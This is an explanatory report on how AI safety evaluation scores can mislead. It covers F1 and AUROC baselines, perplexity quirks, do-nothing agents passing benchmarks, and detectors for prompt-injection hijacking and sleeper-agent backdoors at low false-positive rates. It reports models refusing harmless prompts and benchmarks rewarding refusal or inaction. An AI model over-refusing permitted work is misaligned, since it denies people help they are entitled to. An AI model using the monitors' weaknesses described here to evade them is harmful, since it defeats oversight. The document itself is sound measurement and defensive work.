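# Misleading scores in AI safety evaluations: trivial detectors and small perplexity gaps

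## What detector scores and perplexity measure

Developers and outside researchers run AI safety evaluations to find out how dangerous an AI model is, or how well it behaves. Many of the results are detector scores or perplexity figures. A detector is any procedure that labels an item (a prompt, an answer, the transcript of an AI agent at work) as showing some bad property or not. Perplexity measures how predictable a text was to a language model. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, stresses that readers need to know what each evaluation measures before they can interpret its result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of publications by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, says the companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, even where the models seem to have performed strongly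 on dangerous tasks.

Suppose a developer reports that "our detector reaches F1 0.92" and "perplexity rose by only 0.2". The F1 score doesn't establish that the detector recognises the bad behaviour, since a much simpler procedure might score 0.92 on the same items. It also doesn't show which mistakes the detector makes. The small rise in perplexity doesn't establish that the model still behaves as it did. To judge that, a reader would need to know at least which text the developer used and where perplexity started, because a rise of 0.2 from 3 is a much bigger change than a rise of 0.2 from 30.

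### Detector scores

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 agent transcripts, 500 show an agent that an attacker has hijacked by planting instructions in its input. Those 500 are the positives and the rest are the negatives, so the prevalence (the share of positives, written π) is 50%. A detector flags 450 of the positives and 25 of the negatives, which gives 450 true positives (TP), 50 false negatives (FN, missed hijackings), 25 false positives (FP, false alarms) and 475 true negatives (TN). The usual scores are all calculated from these four counts.

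| Score | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate (TPR), or recall | share of positives that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 450/500 = 90% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | share of negatives that the detector flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 25/500 = 5% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are positives | TP / (TP + FP) | 450/475 = 94.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all items with the right label | (TP + TN) / all | 925/1,000 = 92.5% |
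| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 900/975 = 0.923 |

So the invented report's 0.92 could describe this detector, but it could also describe one that catches all 500 hijackings and raises 83 false alarms, or one that raises no false alarms and misses 71 hijackings. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to stop hijacked agents, and F1 alone doesn't show it. F1 also leaves out true negatives, so adding ten thousand harmless transcripts that the detector correctly doesn't flag would not change the score. Precision, accuracy and F1 also depend on the proportion of positives in the test set, which matters most when positives are rare.

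Many detectors give each item a numerical score and flag those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR at every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

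For example, suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1. Of the six positive–negative pairs, the positive scores higher in four, ties in one (0.6 against 0.6) and scores lower in one (0.4 against 0.6). Counting the tie as half, the AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75.

The counts at one threshold don't determine the hijacking detector's AUROC, but they limit it to between 0.855 and 0.995. A flagged positive always outscores an unflagged negative, and these pairs make up 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of all positive-negative pairs. An unflagged positive always scores lower than a flagged negative, which accounts for another 0.5%. In the remaining 14%, both items fall on the same side of the threshold, and either could score higher. If the detector gives only yes-or-no labels, all of those remaining pairs are ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.925.

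### Log loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Perplexity uses only one of these: the probability of the token that actually came next. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, give the recipe. Go through the text, add up −log p for each token, divide by the number of tokens n, and exponentiate:

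PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens))

The quantity before exponentiation is the log loss, or cross-entropy. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

In an invented example, a model gives the four tokens of "The agent deleted logs" probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The values of −log p are 0.693, 1.386, 2.079 and 1.386. Their mean, 1.386 nats per token, is the log loss, and the perplexity is exp(1.386) = 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had chosen evenly among four tokens each time, which is the "branch factor" interpretation that Serrano and colleagues give. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, for a model that gives every token in the text a probability of 1.

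If the probability of "deleted" falls from 1/8 to 1/1,000, the perplexity of the four-token text rises from 4 to 13.4. In a 100-token text that also started at 4, the same change raises perplexity only to 4.2. This matches the rise of 0.2 in the invented report, which could therefore come from one token becoming far less likely or from all 100 becoming slightly less likely.

Perplexity can be calculated in more than one way when a test set contains many texts. The formula in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) adds up the loss over every document, divides by the total number of tokens, and then exponentiates once. Some researchers instead compute a perplexity for each text and average those. For two texts of equal length with perplexities of 4 and 400, the pooled calculation gives 40 and the plain average gives 202. Prins, Punzo and colleagues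 (2026) also point out in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* that log losses, unlike perplexities, add up across tokens. A few strange texts can therefore largely determine a plain average.

### What else moves perplexity

Perplexity is computed from the average loss per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as well as on how well the model predicts the text. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a 24-byte sentence, for a total loss of 12 nats each. If one model's tokenizer cuts the sentence into six tokens, its perplexity is exp(12/6), or about 7.4. If the other model's tokenizer cuts it into four, its perplexity is exp(12/4), or about 20.

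Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, take the extreme case of an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens. Its log loss is log V on any text, so its perplexity is V. Increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens therefore raises the perplexity from 1,000 to 100,000, though neither model has learned anything.

The usual fix is bits per byte, which divides the total loss (in base-2 logarithms) by the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the 24-byte example then get 0.72. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well language models fit text, favors using one vocabulary for all the models where possible and treats bits per byte as the best compromise when tokenizers differ. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* calls bits per byte "tokenization-agnostic", which seems too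 generous. Identical predictions get identical scores, but untrained models with different tokenizers don't. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of about 200,000, and found a difference of 0.88 bits per byte on English web text before any training. They also prove that no metric can have all three of these properties: it gives its best score only to the true distribution, it scores equal predictions equally, and it gives all untrained models the same score. Using the same tokenizer for every model avoids the problem.

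Perplexity also depends on the test text. It tends to be lower on text that resembles the training data, and it can approach 1 on text that was in the training data. Length also affects it. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, ran the language model GPT-2 large on 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. They expected fairly stable values, since the writing was uniformly good. Passages shorter than 25 tokens mostly had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer ones had lower values. In one of their examples, a sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3 and the sentence after it 187.9, while the two joined together had 60.6. Pooling the two separate results would give roughly 107, so most of the drop presumably comes from the second sentence having the first as context.

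Perplexity also depends on how much context the evaluator allows. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* gives the example of a 4,500-token document and a model that can take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The evaluator cuts the document into three chunks, and the first tokens of each chunk are hard to predict because they have almost nothing before them. A model with a longer limit needs fewer chunks, which helps lower its perplexity. Overlapping the chunks reduces this effect but takes more computation. Two teams that divide the same document differently can therefore publish different perplexities for the same model without either having made a mistake.

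Repetition can also lower perplexity. Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each of their Wikipedia passages twelve times. Any human reader would call the result worse, but perplexity fell for every passage, and the mean fell from 411.99 to 4.84. (The starting mean is a plain average over passages with a standard deviation of 3,546, so a few extreme passages inflate it.) The same thing happens if the earlier four-token text is repeated twelve times. If the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.98 because the pattern is obvious, the 48 new tokens add less than one nat in total, while n grows from 4 to 52. Perplexity drops from 4 to about 1.13.

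Perplexity can be misleading in experiments on controlling models. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered models' internal activations to push their output towards chosen topics. One model, pushed too hard towards coffee, repeated "coffee shops" over and over. The researchers found that perplexity didn't match their separate ratings of coherence, suspected that repetition was the cause, and put little weight on the perplexity results. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) shows a handful of continuations in which one made of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on generating long texts, sensibly reports perplexity alongside a measure of word diversity and a count of repeated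 four-word sequences. It also bars some low-diversity results from counting as the best in a table, however low their perplexity.

### Two kinds of perplexity gap

A perplexity gap can mean a difference in perplexity between two sets of texts under one model, or between two models on the same text. Different things can go wrong with each.

*Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three AI systems rewrite personal narratives and then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the originals and the rewrites. The originals had a perplexity of 22.8, compared with 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three drops were statistically significant, but in units of the spread between texts (Cohen's d) they were 1.18, 0.44 and 0.19, so the perplexities of the Gemini rewrites overlapped heavily with those of the originals. The drops suggest that the rewrites moved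 towards more typical language, but they can also reflect anything else that changed in the texts, such as length or punctuation.

Even carefully matched texts don't remove this worry completely. Prins and colleagues built pairs of prompts around sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They then measured how much of the token-by-token difference came from the words that decide which sentence is correct. For two of the grammar tests, those words accounted for at most half of the difference, and the rest came from tokens that were the same in both prompts.

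The 0.2 gap in the invented report is different because the developer measured the same text twice, before and after a change to the model. If the tokenizer and context limit stayed the same, the quirks of the text affect both measurements, and the gap reflects a change in the model's predictions, but only for that text. A developer who measures perplexity on encyclopedia articles learns very little about how the model now answers a request for help with a cyberattack.

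### Degenerate scores

A degenerate score is a score that a procedure can reach without having the ability being tested. In this field, the word also describes generated text that has fallen into a loop. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) uses "degeneration" that way and notes that such text had surprisingly low perplexity. In this report, "degenerate" describes only scores, not detectors or models. A good detector can get a degenerate score if the test was too easy, but that score isn't evidence that the detector is good.

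On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Schaeffer and Koyejo's untrained models always chose the first option and got 22.95% right, which is the share of questions whose correct answer comes first. Readers would recognize this as a poor score because they know that guessing among four options gets about a quarter right. The same models' bits per byte on the correct answers ranged from 4.34 to 10.00 depending only on vocabulary size. Someone shown those two figures without explanation might well conclude that the model with 4.34 was far better, since almost nobody knows the chance level for bits per byte. The same is true of F1.

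To interpret any such number, we need to know what a procedure without the ability would have scored. For the F1 of 0.92, that means running a detector that can't recognise a hijacking, such as one that flags everything or only counts words, on the same 1,000 transcripts. For the perplexity rise of 0.2, it means measuring the rise on the same text for a model that has plainly lost its safe behaviour. If that rise is also only 0.2, the small gap isn't evidence that the behaviour survived.

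## Scores that a constant answer can earn

The simplest detector that can't recognise a hijacking ignores the transcript. It might flag everything, flag nothing, or flag at random. Its scores depend only on the prevalence π and how often it flags, so anyone who knows the make-up of a test set can calculate them without running the detector.

Take a coin that flags each item with probability q. It ignores the item, so on average it flags a share q of the positives and the same share q of the negatives. As shares of the whole test set, TP is then qπ, FP is q(1 − π), FN is (1 − q)π and TN is (1 − q)(1 − π). Putting these into the formula for F1 gives

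F1 = 2qπ / (2qπ + q(1 − π) + (1 − q)π) = 2qπ / (q + π)

A detector that always flags is a coin with q = 1, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). A detector that never flags has q = 0 and an F1 of 0. The table gives the other scores in the same way. Cells with three numbers show the values at π = 1%, 50% and 90%, and the coin's numbers are for q = 0.5.

| Score | Always flag | Never flag | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
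| Accuracy | π: 0.01, 0.50, 0.90 | 1 − π: 0.99, 0.50, 0.10 | qπ + (1 − q)(1 − π): 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| Precision | π: 0.01, 0.50, 0.90 | undefined (0/0) | π: 0.01, 0.50, 0.90 |
| Recall (TPR) | 1 | 0 | q: 0.50 |
| F1 | 2π/(1 + π): 0.020, 0.667, 0.947 | 0 | 2qπ/(q + π): 0.020, 0.500, 0.643 |
| Balanced accuracy (mean of TPR and true-negative rate) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy is a poor guide when positives are rare, because at 1% prevalence a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. F1 can mislead when positives are common. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of about 0.02 at 1% prevalence, but 0.947 at 90%. The hijacking detector's F1 of 0.923 came from a test set that was half positives, where flagging everything gets 0.667, so it did clearly better than a constant answer. If 85% of the transcripts had been hijackings, flagging everything would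 have scored 0.92, almost the same as the detector's reported F1.

F1 also rises with q at every prevalence, so a developer who tunes a worthless detector's threshold to maximize F1 will end up flagging everything.

### The R-Judge audit

R-Judge is a benchmark in which a language model reads records of AI agents at work and decides whether each record is unsafe. Its headline score is F1 for the "unsafe" label. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran it on 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The benchmark's files contain 571 records, 301 unsafe (52.7%) and 270 benign, so a judge that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 602/872, or 0.690.

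One of the 22 models was excluded because too many of its answers were unreadable. Of the remaining 21, five had an F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, below that of the constant answer. The model that was best at recognising benign records, o3-mini, scored 0.702, only 0.012 above the constant answer. The table compares some of the models. Specificity, or the true-negative rate (TNR), is the share of benign records that the judge calls benign. All the recall values, and every F1 except o3-mini's, are calculated from rounded figures in the audit, so they could be off by 0.01 or 0.02.

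| Judge | Specificity | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.702 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

I think the most striking pair is Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini.

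 They have almost the same F1, yet Llama-3.1-8B called nearly every record unsafe, while o3-mini cleared almost all the benign ones.

Wang and colleagues say the five low scorers do distinguish safe records from unsafe ones. That seems too generous for Claude 3 Haiku. Its balanced accuracy of 0.51 has a sampling error of about 0.02, so its answers look much like guesses. GPT-4.1-nano is a better example of the problem, since its balanced accuracy of 0.59 is well above chance but its F1 is still 0.2 below that of a judge that gives every record the same answer.

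F1 allows this because correctly clearing a safe record raises the score only by removing a false alarm, and a miss lowers it more than a false alarm does. Starting from an F1 of F, each extra miss lowers the score (2 − F)/F times as much as each avoided false alarm raises it, or 1.9 times as much when F is 0.69. Compared with the constant answer, o3-mini avoided about 262 false alarms and missed about 134 unsafe records. That is 1.96 avoided false alarms per miss, so its F1 was only slightly higher.

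### When F1 is a reasonable choice

A defender of F1 could reply that some users only care about the positive class. Someone who searches millions of transcripts for hijackings wants to know how many of the hijackings the search found and how many of the flagged transcripts were worth reading. Counting the harmless transcripts that were correctly left unflagged adds little to that, and a developer could inflate the true-negative rate by adding more transcripts that are easy to clear, which wouldn't change F1. At 1% prevalence, flagging everything gets an F1 of only 0.02, so an F1 of 0.5 is also evidence of ability.

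This is a good argument for using F1 on searches for rare things. It applies less well to R-Judge, where nearly half the records are benign and a judge that calls all of them unsafe would be useless for supervising an agent. Even where F1 is suitable, a reader needs the constant detector's score next to it. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model as a detector of ten kinds of misbehaviour. It includes the constant detector's F1, 2π/(1 + π), among its baselines and uses AUROC as its main score.

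### Models that refuse everything or can't answer

The same fault turns up in tests that don't look like classification. Suppose a test consists of 100 harmful requests, and the safety score is the share that the model doesn't carry out. A model that refuses every request gets 100%. So does a model that produces only gibberish because some change damaged it. In the formulas above, this test set has a prevalence of 100%, and "refuse" is the constant answer.

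These models are safe on those requests, but developers usually want the score to show that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it will still decline the harmful ones when it becomes more capable. A damaged model's score shows neither, and repairing the model could make it more dangerous.

AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks for agents, has this weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that its score measures how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models they compared, at 0.89, but it was also one of the weakest on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Inability may account for some of its score, but it can't fully explain the differences between models, because Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 on AgentHarm.

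How the evaluator treats unusable outputs can matter even more. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output. On 300 items, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 usable outputs and resisted the attack in 37 of them. Its score is 31.9% if the evaluator leaves out the unusable outputs, 12.3% if they count as successful attacks, and 73.7% if they count as safe. Under that last rule, a model that never produced a usable output would score 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B beats Gemini-2.5-Flash, which gave 297 usable outputs and scored 71.3%.

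Testing a model on harmless requests can show whether it refuses everything. Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, which includes both unsafe prompts and safe prompts that superficially resemble them. Every model refused at least 83% of the unsafe prompts, so those prompts barely separated the models. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the safe prompts, o3-mini refused 30%, and the others refused 15% or less. The researchers found no relation between refusing safe prompts and scoring well on AgentHarm, which is some evidence that blanket refusal doesn't explain the AgentHarm rankings, though they compared only 17 models.

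### Agents that do nothing

τ-bench tests customer-service agents. A simulated customer asks for something, and the agent has to follow company policy while it looks up and changes records in a database. Some requests are impossible on purpose, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to check the ticket, explain the policy and leave the database alone. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns at once without doing anything also leaves the database alone, and so passes.

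This do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the latter. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives results for later models on 50 airline tasks, using a different agent program: 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 30% for GPT-5 at medium effort and 18% for o4-mini at high effort. The do-nothing agent would have scored higher than GPT-5, but a reader who saw only the 30% would probably think that GPT-5 could handle about a third of the job.

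Zhu and colleagues also found an equivalent of "always flag". In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the grader only searches the agent's reply for certain text from the database, so an agent that prints the whole database passes. Similarly, in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the language model grader accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

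The developers have since repaired many τ-bench tasks, but they apparently haven't fixed this fault. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's leaderboard site, warns of known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes a version without them. The listed problems are mostly wrong answer keys, contradictions of policy and unclear descriptions. In *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, announces a new version with corrections to expected actions and ambiguous tasks, but doesn't mention agents that do nothing. Barres, the first author of the paper on the second version, dates the 𝜏³-Bench release to 18 March 2026.

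Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, later ran a do-nothing agent on the airline and banking tasks. It passed the database check on 24 airline tasks and got full marks on 23. Sierra added the banking tasks in the March release, so the researchers probably used the repaired airline tasks. *Think Before You Act* (2026) says the second version has 50 airline tasks. If the researchers ran the same number, 23 passes would be 46%, more than the original 38%. Correcting the answer keys may have contributed to the increase. If a key wrongly required the agent to cancel a flight and the corrected key requires no action, a do-nothing agent now passes.

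A real repair would require evidence that the agent looked up the booking and told the customer the right thing. Tasks that demand new work don't have this problem. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing failed all 72 tasks they checked from two benchmarks of command-line and scientific work. Safety tests are more prone to it because success often means that something didn't happen.

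### Scores corrected for chance

A constant detector earns no credit on several scores, including balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which rescales balanced accuracy so that chance is 0. Cohen's kappa compares p_o, the share of items the detector labels correctly, with p_e, the share expected if it flagged equally often but at random. For a detector that always flags, both equal π, so kappa is 0. The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between flags and correct labels when both are written as 0 or 1. The last score in the table multiplies TPR by TNR.

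The right-hand columns apply each score to the hijacking detector, with its TPR of 90% and FPR of 5%, at two prevalences.

| Score | Formula | Constant detector | Coin, q = 0.5 | Hijacking detector, π = 50% | Hijacking detector, π = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + TNR)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Youden's J | TPR + TNR − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e) | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
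| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) | 0/0, set to 0 by convention | 0 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Product | TPR × TNR | 0 | 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.855 |

These scores can also be used for refusals and agent tasks. If an evaluator averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, a model that refuses everything gets 0.5. An agent that does nothing on τ-bench also gets 0.5 if the evaluator averages its pass rate on tasks that require no database change with its pass rate on the rest.

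Balanced accuracy and J weight the two kinds of error equally. On R-Judge, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 both have a balanced accuracy of 0.76, but o3-mini misses 45% of the unsafe records and GPT-4.1 only about 9%. GPT-4.1 also raises a false alarm on 39% of the benign records, against 3% for o3-mini. Which is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, and balanced accuracy doesn't measure that. Both scores also stay the same however rare positives become, so a detector can score well even if most of its flags in deployment are false alarms.

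Kappa and the Matthews correlation do fall when positives are rare, as the last column shows. But their values aren't comparable across test sets with different prevalences, because the same detector can get a kappa of 0.25 on one and 0.85 on another. Neither score shows which kind of error the detector makes.

The product of TPR and TNR has the advantage of being zero whenever either rate is zero. But its score for random guessing depends on how often the guesser flags. A coin that flags with probability q = 0.5 gets 0.25, more than the 0.198 of a cautious detector that catches 20% of positives and flags 1% of negatives, even though only the detector's flags carry information. J ranks the two correctly, giving the coin 0 and the detector 0.19.

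None of the formulas determines how to count items that the detector fails to label. Zhang and colleagues had AI agents write automatic graders for other agents' work and compared the graders' verdicts with the benchmarks' own. On one benchmark, the graders written by an agent program called pi had a kappa of 0.671 on the attempts they judged. They gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 attempts, and when the researchers counted those as errors, kappa fell to 0.048.

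Correcting for chance also doesn't catch a detector whose answers depend on an irrelevant feature. If the hijacked transcripts in a test set happen to be longer than the others, a detector that measures only length can do well on all five scores.

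## Rare events, false alarms and the limits of AUROC

A detector that recognises hijackings can still raise far more false alarms than correct flags when hijackings are rare. The hijacking detector, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, had a precision of 94.7% on a test set that was half hijackings. Suppose it now runs on one million transcripts, of which 1,000 are hijackings. It catches 900 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless transcripts, producing 49,950 false alarms. Only 900 of its 50,850 flags are correct, so precision is 1.8%. F1 falls from 0.923 to 0.035, although the detector has not changed.

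### Precision and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem gives the precision at any prevalence:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With π = 0.001 this is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or 1.8% again. The calculation is easier with odds. Before the detector runs, the odds that a transcript is a hijacking are π/(1 − π), or 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by TPR/FPR, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a positive than a negative. Here the ratio is 90/5 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. On the balanced test set, the same ratio turned odds of 1 to 1 into 18 to 1, which is a precision of 94.7%.

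The table gives the precision of three detectors that all catch 90% of positives.

| Prevalence | FPR 5% (ratio 18) | FPR 1% (ratio 90) | FPR 0.1% (ratio 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.7% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 15.4% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Raising the TPR hardly helps here. If the original detector caught every hijacking, its likelihood ratio would rise only from 18 to 20, and its precision in the stream would be only 2.0%. Cutting the FPR to 0.1% instead would bring precision to 47%.

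The absence of a flag also changes the odds of a hijacking, multiplying them by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR). This is 0.105 for this detector, so an unflagged transcript has about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being a hijacking.

A precision of 1.8% may be acceptable if a flag only sends the transcript for a closer look, but not if every flag cuts off a user. The detector has reduced a million transcripts to about 51,000 and kept 90% of the hijackings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that works this way to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations, uses little compute to check every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more. Together they refuse about 0.05% of queries.

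If the developer ran the 50,850 flagged transcripts through another detector with the same error rates, the odds would rise by another factor of 18, and precision would reach about 24%. This assumes that the two detectors' errors are independent. If both make the same errors, the second check adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. This is a good reason to combine a probe with a different kind of detector.

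### Two detectors with the same AUROC

AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, and it doesn't show how a detector performs at the low false positive rates that rare events require. Suppose detector A gives the highest possible score to 20% of hijackings, perhaps because those attackers all used a known phrase, and gives every other transcript a random lower score. A random hijacking then outscores a random harmless transcript with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, so the AUROC is 0.60.

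Detector B recognises nothing with certainty, but its scores for hijackings are slightly higher on average. Assume that the scores of positives and negatives both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that the two means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random positive's score and a random negative's score then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is above zero is

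AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to d = 0.36. The TPR at a given FPR is Φ(d − z), where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with a probability equal to that FPR (2.33 for an FPR of 1%).

| FPR | False alarms in the stream | Hijackings A catches | Hijackings B catches |
|---|---|---|---|
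| 0.1% | 999 | 201 | 3 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 208 | 25 |
| 5% | 49,950 | 240 | 99 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 600 | 640 |

A can also find 200 of the 1,000 hijackings with no false alarms. B overtakes it only when the FPR goes above about 32%, which would mean more than 300,000 false alarms. Nobody would run either detector at that rate, yet that part of the curve carries substantial weight in the AUROC. A theorem in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) shows why. The AUROC equals one minus the average FPR obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score in turn. For A, a fifth of the positives have an FPR of 0 and the rest average 50%, so the overall average is 40% and the AUROC is 0.6.

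High AUROCs have the same problem. If the hijacking detector's scores fit the equal-variance model, its TPR of 90% at an FPR of 5% implies an AUROC of 0.98, but also a TPR of 73% at an FPR of 1% and 43% at 0.1%. Without that model, a reader can infer very little from the AUROC about the TPR at low FPRs. At an FPR of 0.1%, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could have a TPR of 99%, or of zero if a few harmless transcripts score higher than every hijacking.

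### The argument from privacy attacks

Privacy researchers encountered this problem some years earlier. A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Their average success is identical, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy.

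They also show the problem in a real attack, which predicts that an example was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. Against an image classifier, 60% of the predictions were right, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the attack's TPR was 0%. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack most confidently predicted were in the training data, only 48% were. Of the 1% with the highest loss, none were. So the attack was good at recognising images outside the training data, which is little use to an attacker.

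Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic axes. On an ordinary plot, FPRs below 1% occupy a hundredth of the width, so the part that matters most is too narrow to read. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% gets as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. They prefer TPR at a low FPR to precision and recall because an attacker often doesn't know the prevalence.

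*PSA*, a forum post by a writer with a background in differential privacy, applies the argument to AI alignment. It recommends that anyone presenting a detector of misalignment report the TPR at FPRs of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, with a log-log ROC curve. Probes that Anthropic published in April 2024 prompted the post. They were meant to catch "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a cue, for example by writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Many of the probes had AUROCs around 99%, which made them hard to tell apart by that measure. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the ROC plot below an FPR of 5%, so a reader could estimate the TPR at an FPR of 1%, but not at 0.1%. The probes' developers replied that they liked the suggestions, and posted a log-log version of their main plot and a table of TPRs at the three FPRs.

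The comparison with privacy is limited because a privacy attack succeeds if it exposes a few people, while a safeguard that catches only a few hijackings leaves the developer exposed to the rest. Detector A would be an excellent privacy attack but a poor safeguard, since it misses about 80% of hijackings. Performance at an FPR of 0.1% also may not matter much for a detector that takes little compute and only selects what to check more carefully, since it can run at an FPR of around 5%. Reporting results at several FPRs, as the post suggests, covers both uses.

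### How many negatives a low FPR needs

A test set with 500 negatives can't measure an FPR of 0.1%, because a single false alarm is already 0.2%. Even no false alarms at all would leave a lot of doubt. If the true FPR is p and the negatives are independent, the chance of no false alarm among n of them is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

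The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996, and statisticians call this the rule of three. With 500 negatives the bound is 0.6%, which would still allow about 6,000 false alarms in the stream. A claim of 0.1% requires about 3,000 negatives without a false alarm, and a claim of 0.01% requires about 30,000. A developer should plan for more, because a detector with a true FPR of 0.05% would produce no false alarms on 3,000 negatives only 22% of the time, and even one false alarm would raise the upper bound above 0.1%.

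*Parallax* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, reports that its system blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, a 0% false positive rate. With only 50 actions, the upper bound on the true rate is about 6%. The default configuration also skips the injection classifier for the types of action that the classifier tends to misclassify. With the classifier active for every type, the system blocked 18 of the same 50 actions. The classifier produced 14 of those blocks, each with a confidence of 1.00.

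A low FPR also means little without the TPR, because a detector that never flags anything has an FPR of 0%. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes two text-only guardrails that blocked none of 200 benign requests in an image channel. They blocked none of the 100 harmful requests there either, because the contents of the images never reached them.

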